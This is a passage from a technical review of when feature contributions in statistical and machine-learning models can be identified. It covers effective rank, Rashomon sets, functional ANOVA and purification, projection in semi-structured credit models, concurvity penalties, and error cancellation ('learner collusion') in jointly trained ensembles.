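Kuskova and colleagues treat a low effective rank as a warning that contributions may not be recoverable, but they note that a high one does not guarantee recovery. For example, when x₂ = x₁², with x₁ symmetric around zero and both variables standardized, the effective rank is 2, the maximum, although the terms are not identifiable. Low values can mislead too. Two independent variables with variances of 100 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.02, so analysts should standardize their variables first. Normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.99 still fill a product region, so a low value may mean that recovery requires more data, not that it is impossible.

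In a simulation with four independent sources, two of which modulated the other two, the model found both true modulators in 0 of 5 runs with 1,000 time steps, 4 of 5 with 5,000, and 5 of 5 with 25,000 or more. Kuskova and colleagues then made the two modulators increasingly correlated, with 25,000 steps and ten runs at each level. As the correlation rose, the effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54. It started below its maximum of 4 (two variables at two lags) because successive values of each series are themselves correlated. Recovery was erratic at intermediate correlations and fell to 0 of 10 runs at correlations of 0.99 and 1. A much longer series might help at 0.99 but not at 1, as with near and exact ties between features.

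### Three real datasets

Kuskova and colleagues also tried the model on air quality in Beijing, world development indicators and stock-market volatility.

| Effect under study | Expected modulator | Effective rank | Modulator ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide on ozone, four Beijing sites | Temperature | 4.0 to 4.1 | Temperature at all four sites |
| Fine particles on coarser particles, same sites | Wind speed | About 3 or less | Dewpoint at three sites, wind speed at none |
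| Resource rents on economic growth | Investment | 4.47 | Investment in one run, trade openness in another |
| Volatility in one stock market on another | S&P 500 index | 1.5 to 2.0 | A different index for each of four markets |

The ozone result is the most convincing because it matches textbook chemistry, it appeared at four separate sites, and temperature scored between 2 and 59 times as high as the runner-up. The particle result is harder to interpret. Kuskova and colleagues count it as a failure to recover the modulator, consistent with its lower effective rank, but wind speed may have been the wrong modulator to expect. Dewpoint is a plausible modulator because particles grow as they absorb moisture. An effective rank of 3 is also not always too low, since the simulation began at 3.00 and recovery worked there.

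For the development data, the paper gives the effective rank as 4.47 out of a possible 4. The formula can't produce that, so one of the numbers must be a misprint. In any case, the two runs disagreed, the gates were weak, and some slopes changed sign between runs. An additive model without gates predicted better, with an error of 1.19 against 1.26, so there may have been little interaction to find.

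The volatility data covered eight stock indices over 2,615 trading days, with correlations of up to 0.94 between them. Two runs agreed on the top modulator only 44% of the time, yet within each run the top modulator scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the next one. A large lead in one run is therefore little evidence that the same modulator would rank first in another.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

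Kuskova and colleagues recommend fitting every such model twice, from different random seeds. If the same data and procedure give two different modulators, neither result deserves much trust, but the disagreement doesn't reveal its cause. In another of their simulations, the inputs were independent, but one seed led the gated model to the wrong modulators at all three sample sizes. A rival model with a separate term for each pair of variables found the true interactions in all 15 of its runs, against 12 of 15 for the gated model, so the data were sufficient to identify them and the failure came from training with that seed.

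Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because every run can share the same bias. In the example of two outputs that had to total 10, a hundred runs of gradient descent from zero would all give 5 and 5, even though the data don't favor that split over any other. Neural networks start from random weights, but if those weights are small, every run starts near the same function. Runs also share a bias toward smooth curves, and sometimes update the features in the same fixed order.

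Averaging has a similar effect. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features, so a contribution here is a share of credit. When two features are collinear and interchangeable, retraining reverses their ranking up to half the time, and 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed had unstable rankings. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, and interchangeable features tied. The tie summarizes the ranking fairly, but the equal shares behind it come from the averaging, and a model that used only one of the two features could fit just as well.

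Changing the type of model is a harder test than changing the seed. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets, using only cases where both models gave the same yes-or-no prediction. Feature rankings were identical for models of the same type trained on the same data split. Rankings from tree-based and linear models agreed far less, and across the whole study the rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the models, since two models can give the same answer with different probabilities, and a linear model can't represent interactions. Even so, perfect agreement within one type of model did not mean that another accurate model would give the same ranking.

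Di Cecco applies the same caution to the agreement between fitting methods on the housing data. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco attributes the similarity of the methods' curves for those features partly to a shared bias toward smooth functions.

### Reporting a range of contributions

Instead of choosing one model, researchers can report how much a contribution varies among all the good ones. The Rashomon set is the set of models in a given class whose loss is at most some threshold, often 1% above the best achievable. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 used "Rashomon effect" to mean that equally accurate models can describe the data differently.

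A linear model with two features shows how it works. Let Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + noise, where the features and the noise all have variance 1 and the features have correlation ρ. If the analyst accepts any model whose mean squared error is within 1% of the minimum, the coefficient of X₁ can be anywhere in

0.5 ± √(0.01 / (1 − ρ²))

With no correlation, the coefficient can range from 0.4 to 0.6. At ρ = 0.99 it can range from −0.21 to 1.21, so it could be positive or negative, while the sum of the two coefficients stays between 0.90 and 1.10. Unlimited data would make the coefficient identifiable but would not change this range. The range measures how far a contribution can move within the loss of accuracy that the analyst has decided to ignore, so it depends on that threshold.

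Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, compute such ranges for additive models whose curves are step functions. Near the best model the loss is roughly quadratic, so they approximate the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid in the space of step heights. They search this ellipsoid for the lowest and highest importance each feature can have, measured by the average size of its term. In a diabetes dataset with a 1% threshold, glucose remained important even in the model that relied on it least.

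The set can also show whether a detail of one curve matters. In the diabetes data, the best model's curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a curve without the jump, no model in their approximate set matched the request, and the closest one kept a small step. They also checked a sharp drop near 330 in the blood-oxygen curve from intensive-care records. They sampled 10,000 models from the set and found that 7,012 had a downward jump there, while some of the others had an upward one. The interval held only about 0.012% of the data, so even a huge jump in either direction hardly changed the loss.

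These ranges cover only one class of models, so they can miss the kind of disagreement that Thackshanaramana found between trees and linear models. The features also can't all reach the top of their ranges at once, because when one gains importance, the features correlated with it lose some. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports a distribution of importance over the set, rather than only the endpoints.

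Zhang and colleagues recommend giving domain experts several good models instead of one, because an additive model can't determine which features belong in it. They accept that a single model with reproducible curves may be enough to automate a decision, but they consider it unsafe to rely on one set of features with minimal error when trying to learn about the data.

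## Rules for choosing one decomposition among many

When several decompositions fit equally well, an analyst can adopt a rule that selects one of them. The rule makes the answer unique, but that doesn't make it true, and another rule may select a different answer. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give an equation that shows how far two answers can differ:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

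Both sides are the same function. Each has two main effects, which are terms that depend on one feature alone, and an interaction, which depends on both. The main effect of x₁ slopes upward on the left and downward on the right. Even independent features and unlimited data would not determine which decomposition to use, because any function of x₁ is also a function of x₁ and x₂, so it can go in either the main effect or the interaction.

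### Centring

The simplest rule requires every term to average zero and puts the overall average in the constant. This prevents an analyst from shifting one curve up and another down, but it doesn't fix the sign of the main effect. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, write out the whole family of equivalent forms. For any numbers α and β,

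a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂ = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x₁ + (c + dα)x₂ + d(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

The right side of the opening equation has α = 0 and β = −2. Setting α = β = −1 removes both main effects and leaves (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1.

Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. The product (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β) has mean ρ + αβ, so it is centred exactly when αβ = −ρ, which infinitely many pairs (α, β) satisfy. If the features are uncorrelated, α can be 0 and β can be anything, so both sides of the opening equation are already centred.

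Centring does even less to determine the decomposition when a model passes the sum through another function. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, study networks that add up learned curves of single features and feed the total into another learned curve. Multiplying all the inner curves by −1 and reversing the sign of the outer curve's input leaves the output unchanged. The fitted function can therefore converge on the true one as the data grow, while its inner curves keep changing sign. For a model with one outer curve, Liu and colleagues prove that fixing the scale as well as the centre leaves only this overall sign undetermined, if the outer curve is strictly monotone and at least two inner curves are not constant.

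### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) has a stricter averaging rule. Each term must average zero over each of its own inputs separately, whatever the values of the others. With independent inputs the recipe is:

- The constant is the average of the function.
- The main effect of x₁ is the average over x₂ at each fixed value of x₁, minus the constant.
- The interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects.

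If x₂ has mean 0, the term x₁(x₂ + 2) breaks the rule, because at a fixed x₁ it averages 2x₁. Moving 2x₁ into the main effect turns −x₁ into x₁, and the two sides of the opening equation become identical.

The result depends on the distribution the analyst averages over. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent inputs whose means are m₁ and m₂, the main effect of x₁ is (1 + m₂)(x₁ − m₁).

| Reference distribution | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
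|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both means 0 | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 for both | 1.25 | 1.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 1.5(x₂ − 0.5) | (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) |
| Mean 0 for x₁, mean −2 for x₂ | −2 | −x₁ | x₂ + 2 | x₁(x₂ + 2) |

The first and last rows are the two sides of the opening equation, apart from a constant that moves between terms. Each side is therefore the correct functional ANOVA for some population. All three rows decompose the same function. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that, in general, the decomposition is unique only once the analyst has chosen a single distribution, which analysts in environmental and climate science can't always do.

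Park and colleagues apply the rule to SCAN, a neural network whose building blocks each combine curves of a few features. Training determines which features each block combines, and so which interactions the network includes. After training, the method drops negligible weights and computes the functional ANOVA of the remaining network. It draws each feature's values independently from the data and considers only the feature sets selected in training, so the calculation takes a few seconds even with 100 inputs. On Madelon, a synthetic benchmark in which only a few of 500 features matter, SCAN was about as accurate as XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method.

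Park and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, SCAN selects exactly the true set of terms. They define the true terms by applying the same averaging rule to the true function. The theorem therefore shows that SCAN recovers the terms that this rule defines, but it gives no independent reason to prefer the rule.

Drawing features independently also creates combinations that never occur. At the invented firm, it would pair every age with every length of experience. Pay models A and C contain no interactions, so functional ANOVA would only centre their curves. The curves for experience would still differ, because the rule gives one decomposition for each function, and A and C are different functions.

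### Dependent inputs

Hooker proposed a version of functional ANOVA in 2007 that averages over the joint distribution of the inputs, so combinations that never occur have no weight. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces the central condition to work by Stone in 1994 and Huang in 1998. With two features, the condition requires the interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone, though the two main effects may still be correlated with each other. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) explains that the condition is meant to ensure that a term in several features contains only information that no smaller set of those features provides.

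The constant and the main effects together are therefore the best additive fit to the function. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs, that fit includes a parabola in each feature, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9. Under Hooker's rule, each parabola belongs in the main effect because a function of one feature can express it, though an analyst who wants the interaction kept separate will regard it as a distortion.

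Hooker's rule gives weight only to combinations of feature values that occur, so pay models A and C count as the same function. The rule has no unique answer when one feature exactly determines another, so it can't be used to choose between the two models. It determines what belongs in an interaction but doesn't resolve concurvity between main effects.

### Purification

Lengerich, Hooker and colleagues developed an algorithm that computes this kind of decomposition for tree-based models without changing their predictions. These models are piecewise constant, so the interaction between two features is a table of numbers. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from the table and adds it to one feature's main effect, then does the same with the columns and the other feature. It repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero, then moves the averages of the main effects into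 the constant.

For example, suppose a model stores the logical function AND entirely as an interaction, and all four input pairs are equally common. AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

| Step | Constant | X₁ effect at 0 and 1 | X₂ effect at 0 and 1 | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Move row averages | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5 |
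| Move column averages | 0 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| Centre the X₁ effect | 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |

Purifying OR gives the same main effects as purifying AND, a constant of 0.75, and the same interaction with its signs reversed. If X₂ were independent of X₁ and equal to 1 nine times out of ten, the main effect of X₁ in AND would rise by 0.9 instead of 0.5 as X₁ goes from 0 to 1.

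On the California housing data, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude in a boosted-tree model put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco on the interaction table. In models of the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, purified main effects agreed much more closely across model types, although their strength varied a lot with the reference distribution. The curve for blood urea nitrogen in a model of intensive-care mortality also changed with the distribution, but the curve for age barely changed in a model that had fitted its main effects first.

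Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the correct reference, but analysts have to estimate it. The researchers try a uniform distribution, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale of the outcome. For example, taking the logarithm of the product x₁x₂ removes its interaction, because the result is the sum log x₁ + log x₂.

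The choice of form can also affect research conclusions. An earlier simulation study appeared to show that random forests, which average many decision trees, are poor at learning interactions between genetic variants. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas used to generate its data and found that the "interaction only" and "synergistic" formulas had equally strong interactions, but the synergistic formula's main effects were three times as large. They concluded that random forests more readily recover interactions between variants with strong main effects, which is a more optimistic reading of the same results.

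### Separating a neural network from a linear model

Some developers add a neural network to a linear model, hoping to keep readable coefficients while the network picks up everything else. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, use this design to predict loan defaults:

log-odds of default = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + network(z)

If z includes the features in x, the network can take over any part of the linear effect. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) describes a case in which the network captured nearly all of it.

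Orthogonal projection assigns any linear effect of x to the linear part of the model. For each feature in the network's last hidden layer, the method fits a linear regression on x across the sample and keeps only the residuals. The network's term is a weighted sum of those residuals, so it contains no linear function of x. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the linear coefficients identifiable. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers only the linear part, since the network itself is rarely identifiable. *deepregression* (2021), which presents software for such models, tests the method on 1,000 simulated observations of y = 2x plus noise. The model recovers the linear effect even though the network also receives x.

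That test is easy because the true relationship is a straight line. Suppose instead that y = x³ − 2x. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, projection gives a coefficient of 1 and leaves x³ − 3x to the network. Yet y falls as x rises for the 59% of observations with x between about −0.82 and 0.82, despite the positive coefficient. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the coefficient for the same function is −1.4.

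Medina-Olivares and colleagues measure how often such contradictions occur. They move a feature in the direction that raises risk according to its coefficient, then count the applicants whose predicted risk under the full model falls. The table gives this rate for the worst feature in four of their eight datasets. It also gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. These results omit the method's optional penalty for unfairness between groups.

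| Dataset | Linear part's share of variation in log-odds | Contradictions, worst feature | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, FINDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 98% | 5% | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| UK Credit | 75% | 43% | 0.712 | 0.722 |
| Taiwan | 53% | 47% | 0.722 | 0.774 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 40% | 22% | 0.669 | 0.850 |

In the Thomas data, the coefficients describe nearly the whole model. In the Taiwan data, the sign of the worst coefficient is only slightly better than chance at predicting what the model does for an individual applicant. Projection identified the coefficients in both cases, so Medina-Olivares and colleagues call identifiability necessary but not sufficient for interpretation.

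They also check how often the linear part and the full model make the same yes-or-no decision. For UK Credit the two never disagreed, but this is weak reassurance because only 4% of those applicants defaulted, so few predictions from either version are likely to come near the 50% threshold. In the Taiwan data, the two disagreed on 8% of decisions.

### A penalty on correlated terms

None of these rules resolves concurvity between main effects. Siems and colleagues address it during training by adding a penalty to the prediction loss:

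total loss = prediction loss + λR

R = average of |Corr(fᵢ(Xᵢ), fⱼ(Xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When R is zero, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances, so the terms can't cancel unless they are all constant.

This rules out cancellation within one model, but two different models can both have R = 0. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are identical and the target is x. Choose any function q with the same variance as x, and set

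f₁ = (x + q(x))/2 and f₂ = (x − q(x))/2

The terms add up to x, and their covariance, (Var x − Var q)/4, is zero. Infinitely many choices of q are possible, so there are infinitely many perfect models with uncorrelated terms.

Siems and colleagues tested the penalty on a target equal to X₁, with X₂ as a second feature. When the two features were identical, the penalized models tended to rely on one of them, and which one varied with the random start. At a correlation of 0.9, they relied more often on X₁, the correct feature. When the features were independent, the penalty made little difference. Moderate penalties removed the correlation between the terms with almost no loss of accuracy.

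In the experiment with X₂ = |X₁| and a target equal to X₂, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two terms from 0.92 to −0.03, but the terms were still dependent. For the sum to equal |X₁|, the first term can depend on X₁ only through its absolute value, so both terms are functions of |X₁|.

For the time series with daily and weekly cycles, the penalty removed the fast oscillations that had cancelled each other, with only a small increase in error. A person looking at the plots could then tell the two cycles apart. However, the formula treats both components alike, so it does not favor putting a wave that repeats once a day in the daily component.

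The penalty reduced accuracy more on real data. For California housing, R fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, but the validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. Unlike purification, which re-describes a model without changing its predictions, this penalty can produce a different and less accurate model. The importance of longitude and latitude also split into two groups across random starts, which suggests that the model relied on one feature in some runs and on the other in the rest.

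The penalty can also favour a wrong answer. If Y = X₁ + X₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.9, so do the true terms, and the penalty pushes the model away from them. In the test with two linear features, the true effect of X₂ was zero, which suits a method that tends to select one feature from a correlated pair.

Zhang and colleagues make two objections. With identical features, either one could be the "right" choice, so the selection is arbitrary. Their other objection is that uncorrelated curves can still be hard to understand. They trained neural additive models on

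f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

where the features had a correlation of 0.9. As the penalty grew, the learned terms became less correlated but remained dependent in a nonlinear way, and the separate effect of each feature was still unclear. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing a measure of general dependence instead. That would address the second objection but not the first.

Their example also shows how much depends on the form in which someone writes a function. They describe the individual effects as sloping downward, because the formula contains −0.1x₁ and −0.1x₂. But min(x₁, x₂) equals (x₁ + x₂)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2, so the same function is

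0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|

and now both individual effects slope upward. Functional ANOVA with independent standard normal inputs gives a third answer, in which the main effect of x₁ rises until x₁ reaches about 1.28 and then falls.

### When a stated convention is enough

A convention can be useful for comparing models even if it isn't true. If two models compute the same function but store it differently, purifying both with the same reference distribution gives them the same terms, so any difference between the purified terms of two models reflects a difference between their functions. Analysts can also use Shapley values as a convention in this way.

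Suppose a bank updates its credit model every quarter and wants to know whether the effect of income has changed. It can find out by decomposing the old and new versions with the same rule over the same sample of applicants. If the bank replaces the sample each quarter, the income curve may change even when the model doesn't, just as the slope of x₁ went from 1 to −1 when only the mean of x₂ changed.

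Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, show how this can distort a comparison of two hospitals. One may have lower mortality because its patients are healthier or because its care is better. Suppose care is equally good, so the outcome in both hospitals is x₁ + x₂, but x₁ averages 0 among patients in the first and μ among patients in the second. When functional ANOVA is computed separately for each hospital, the main effect of x₁ is x₁ in the first and x₁ − μ in the second. An analyst who compares these terms will find a difference of −μ and wrongly attribute it to care. The constant differs by +μ, so the terms still add up to the correct outcome.

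Quintero and colleagues show that a decomposition that doesn't depend on the input distribution avoids this error. Using one reference population for both hospitals also avoids it. A shared reference makes the two descriptions comparable, but we still can't tell which of two features that always move together affects the outcome.

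## Errors that cancel between jointly trained predictors

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, called its members. The members usually receive the same inputs and predict the same target, so they can substitute for one another even more easily than correlated features can.

Suppose a model averages the outputs of two jointly trained predictors, and the target is 10. The average is 10 if both predict 10, but also if one predicts 3 and the other 17. A loss computed from the average is the same for both pairs. If one predictor fails and the model uses only the other, the prediction stays at 10 with the first pair but becomes 3 or 17 with the second.

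### The ambiguity decomposition

Let fⱼ be the prediction of member j, f̄ the average over all members, and y the target. Each member's error has two parts:

fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

average of (fⱼ − y)² = average of (fⱼ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

or, rearranged,

ensemble loss = mean individual loss − diversity

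Diversity here is the average squared distance between the members and their average. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result, the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994.

| Members' predictions | Average | Mean individual loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 17 | 10 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| 9 and 13 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Diversity is never negative, so an ensemble does at least as well as its members do on average. This is the standard argument for ensembles, but it doesn't show that more diversity is better. The second pair has the most diversity in the table only because its members are so inaccurate.

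### Independent and joint training

Independent training minimizes the mean individual loss, and joint training minimizes the ensemble loss. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, study a mixture of the two:

training loss = (1 − β) × mean individual loss + β × ensemble loss

Training is independent at β = 0 and joint at β = 1. On the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, joint training did worse than independent training for all eight network designs, even though it optimizes the performance of the ensemble, which is what users care about. Five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks classified 62.74% of test images correctly, against 68.10% for five trained independently. The gap ranged from about 4 percentage points for ResNet-34 to about 14 for SqueezeNet.

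Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to "learner collusion", in which ensemble members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel. They looked for three signs of it in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks trained on four tabular regression datasets.

The first sign was excessive diversity. On test data, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose steeply near β = 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error.

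To look for the second sign, they removed each member's constant offset from the ensemble. If one member's predictions are on average 7 below the ensemble's, the correction adds 7 to all of them. The corrections sum to zero across members, so the ensemble's predictions don't change. At β = 1, the corrections typically removed about half of the diversity.

The third was dependence between members. Jeffares and colleagues dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random and averaged the predictions of the rest. The error rose sharply for ensembles trained at or near β = 1 and very little for the others.

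These results are good evidence that jointly trained members compensate for one another, but the third test adds little to the first. If k of M members remain, chosen at random, the expected squared error rises by exactly

diversity × (M − k) / (k(M − 1))

Dropping six of ten members increases the error by one sixth of the diversity. The increase would be the same for any ensemble with the same diversity, whether its members differed in useful or arbitrary ways.

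The offsets also can't directly explain the poor accuracy. They cancel on every input, including new ones, so like the harmless constants in additive models, they don't change the ensemble's prediction, though they make a member's prediction misleading on its own. Any direct harm to the ensemble must come from the other half of the diversity, which varies with the input and may cancel on the training data but not on other data.

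There is some evidence of such harm. On the CIFAR image datasets, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss. On one regression dataset, about Facebook posts, diversity became very large but test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature held nearly all the predictive information there, so the ensemble had little to gain from real diversity.

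### Is it collusion?

Jeffares and colleagues argue that ensemble members gain by moving apart, because the joint loss is the mean individual loss minus diversity, and diversity is easy to inflate. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) object in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* that if members move apart without changing their average, the mean individual loss rises by exactly as much as the diversity, so the joint loss stays the same.

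The objection is correct, as another way of writing the training loss makes clear:

training loss = ensemble loss + (1 − β) × diversity

For the members that predict 3 and 17, the penalty on diversity is 49 at β = 0, 4.9 at β = 0.9 and zero at β = 1. Joint training therefore removes the penalty without adding a reward. Diversity is rewarded only when β is above 1, and Jeffares and colleagues prove that the loss then has no lower limit, because members can keep moving apart forever.

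Jeffares and colleagues show in an appendix why the members can spread out. They write each prediction as a shared prediction plus an offset for that member. Independent training has one best solution, in which every member predicts the target. Joint training accepts any offsets, however large, as long as the predictions average to the target. This makes large offsets possible but doesn't show that training will produce them. In the paper's training curves, diversity rises early, before individual errors fall. Jeffares and colleagues explain that diversity is trivial to inflate, while accuracy requires solving the task.

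A calculation by Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, suggests a simpler explanation. They studied the same mixture of losses and found that its curvature in cancelling directions is only 1 − β times its curvature in the direction that changes the average. As β approaches 1, the force that pulls members back together disappears. With two members, squared error and outputs that gradient descent can adjust freely, the effect is easy to compute:

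| β | Share of the gap between members that remains once 99% of the average's error is gone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |

Random starting weights create differences between members, and noisy updates and uneven responses to the same error signal can add more. Near β = 1, almost nothing corrects these differences. This probably explains much of the sudden rise in diversity, and it doesn't require a loss that rewards disagreement. At least for squared error, "uncorrected drift" would be a more accurate name than "collusion".

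Jeffares and colleagues also show that, for squared error, the mixed loss is equivalent to giving every member a target that overshoots the true value to compensate for the ensemble's error. The overshoot equals that error at β = 0.75 and is nine times as large at β = 0.99. If the true value is 10 and the ensemble predicts 8, each member's target at β = 0.99 is 28. Such extreme targets could make training unstable, but they are the same for every member, so they don't in themselves make the members' predictions diverge.

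### Members that stop learning

The drift explanation is less complete for classifiers that average their members' probabilities. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect in these classifiers. Joint training weights each member's learning signal on an example by that member's "responsibility", the probability it gives the correct answer divided by the sum of all members' probabilities for that answer.

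Suppose one of two members gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. Their responsibilities are about 0.99 and 0.01. The second member has the larger error but receives almost no training signal, because the first already gives the correct answer a high probability. Under independent training, both members' errors would count equally.

Lin and colleagues tested this on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Each ensemble had eight members, which shared one frozen model and differed only in their adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The table shows losses on the training data for the model Qwen3-4B, where the weight on individual loss is 1 − β.

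| Weight on individual loss | Ensemble loss | Mean individual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (joint) | 0.2610 | 4.3658 |
| 0.01 | 0.1566 | 0.3840 |
| 0.1 | 0.0199 | 0.0607 |
| 1 (independent) | 0.0039 | 0.0051 |

Joint training had the highest training loss of any setting, even though that was the loss it was minimizing. Overfitting can't explain a high training loss, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the optimization failed. They trained each setting only once, but the pattern was similar on new questions, where joint training was the least accurate setting for all four language models tested and had the highest ensemble loss for three.

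With another model, Llama 3.2-3B, every jointly trained member had a higher loss than uniform guessing, even though the ensemble predicted well. Three of the eight members chose the same answer letter on every question of one benchmark. Members can have such high losses in a good ensemble because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, suppose that on each four-option question, one of two members gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 and the other gives it 0.001, and each member is right half the time. Each member's mean loss is about 3.5, against 1.4 for guessing, but averaging their probabilities gives the ensemble a loss of only 0.7.

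After these members had made one pass through the data, Lin and colleagues gave individual loss a weight of 0.1. The spread between the members' losses collapsed within about 20 training steps, and the ensemble's training loss fell below that of a copy that continued with joint training alone. Going from 8 to 16 members raised the loss on new questions from 0.61 to 0.96 under joint training alone, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.39 with the small individual weight.

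Joint training would in theory be easier if it could optimize over all possible distributions of ensemble members. In *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that the ensemble's loss is then convex, and so has no poor local minima. But they point out that this convexity doesn't carry over to real training, which adjusts a fixed number of members.

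The mechanism Lin and colleagues describe overlaps with learner collusion more than they suggest. They distinguish the two because theirs concerns optimization rather than generalization. But Jeffares and colleagues also found, in their CIFAR training curves, that joint training reduces its own loss more slowly, and in an appendix they attribute this to a harder optimization problem. Responsibilities can't explain their regression results, though, because averaging predictions under squared error gives every member the same training signal.

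### When members need one another

A small weight on individual loss works well partly because it lets members specialize. Lin and colleagues show this with a simulation in which specialization is necessary. Points lie in a square divided into quadrants. The label is always 1 in the lower right, always 0 in the upper left, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the other two. A single logistic regression can't fit this pattern because it can draw only one straight boundary. Two can fit it together if one separates left from right and the other separates top from bottom. They agree in the two predictable quadrants and disagree in the other two, where their average is 50%.

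With eight members, 14 of 24 jointly trained runs were stuck in a wrong arrangement partway through training, and nine were still stuck after five times as long. With a weight of just 0.01 on individual loss, all 24 runs soon reached the right arrangement, which has four members of each kind. However, the few joint runs that succeeded had a slightly lower loss on new data than the runs with this penalty, 0.362 against 0.376. At a weight above roughly 0.25, members stopped specializing and converged on a single compromise.

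The size of the members also matters. Webb and colleagues trained 256 tiny networks, each with four hidden units, to classify images of clothing. Independent training gave an error of 16.3%. With β = 0.95 it was 10.3%, almost matching the 10.2% of one large network with the same total number of parameters. Larger networks on the harder CIFAR-100 benchmark showed the opposite pattern:

| Ensemble | Error, independent | Error, β = 0.5 | Error, joint |
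|---|---|---|---|
| 16 smaller networks | 25.0% | 23.5% | 29.6% |
| 8 medium networks | 19.9% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| 4 larger networks | 17.8% | 18.8% | 22.1% |

When large networks were trained jointly as an ensemble, one member became accurate and the rest stayed poor. Webb and colleagues could tell which one it would be by the third pass through the data. When the members were tiny, no single one could take over, but the jointly trained ensemble depended on every member, whereas an ensemble trained at β = 0.99 kept the same accuracy even after losing more than half of its members.

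Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found a similar dependence on network size in nearly 600 ensembles. Encouraging diversity helped small networks and harmed large ones. They attribute this to large networks already being right and confident on most inputs. If every member gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the members can hardly disagree more unless some get worse.

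Joint training can also succeed when members share all their weights. Özdogan and colleagues trained one network to recognize speech sounds from magnetic recordings of a listener's brain. The network scored each of 100 noisy recordings of the same sound, and the loss depended only on the average score. Its accuracy, averaged over the 39 sounds, was 64.1%. Averaging the recordings before scoring them gave 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the resulting probabilities gave 11.3%. The method was the most accurate in six of seven settings, but on imagined digits it reached 41.8%, compared with 52.6% for another method.

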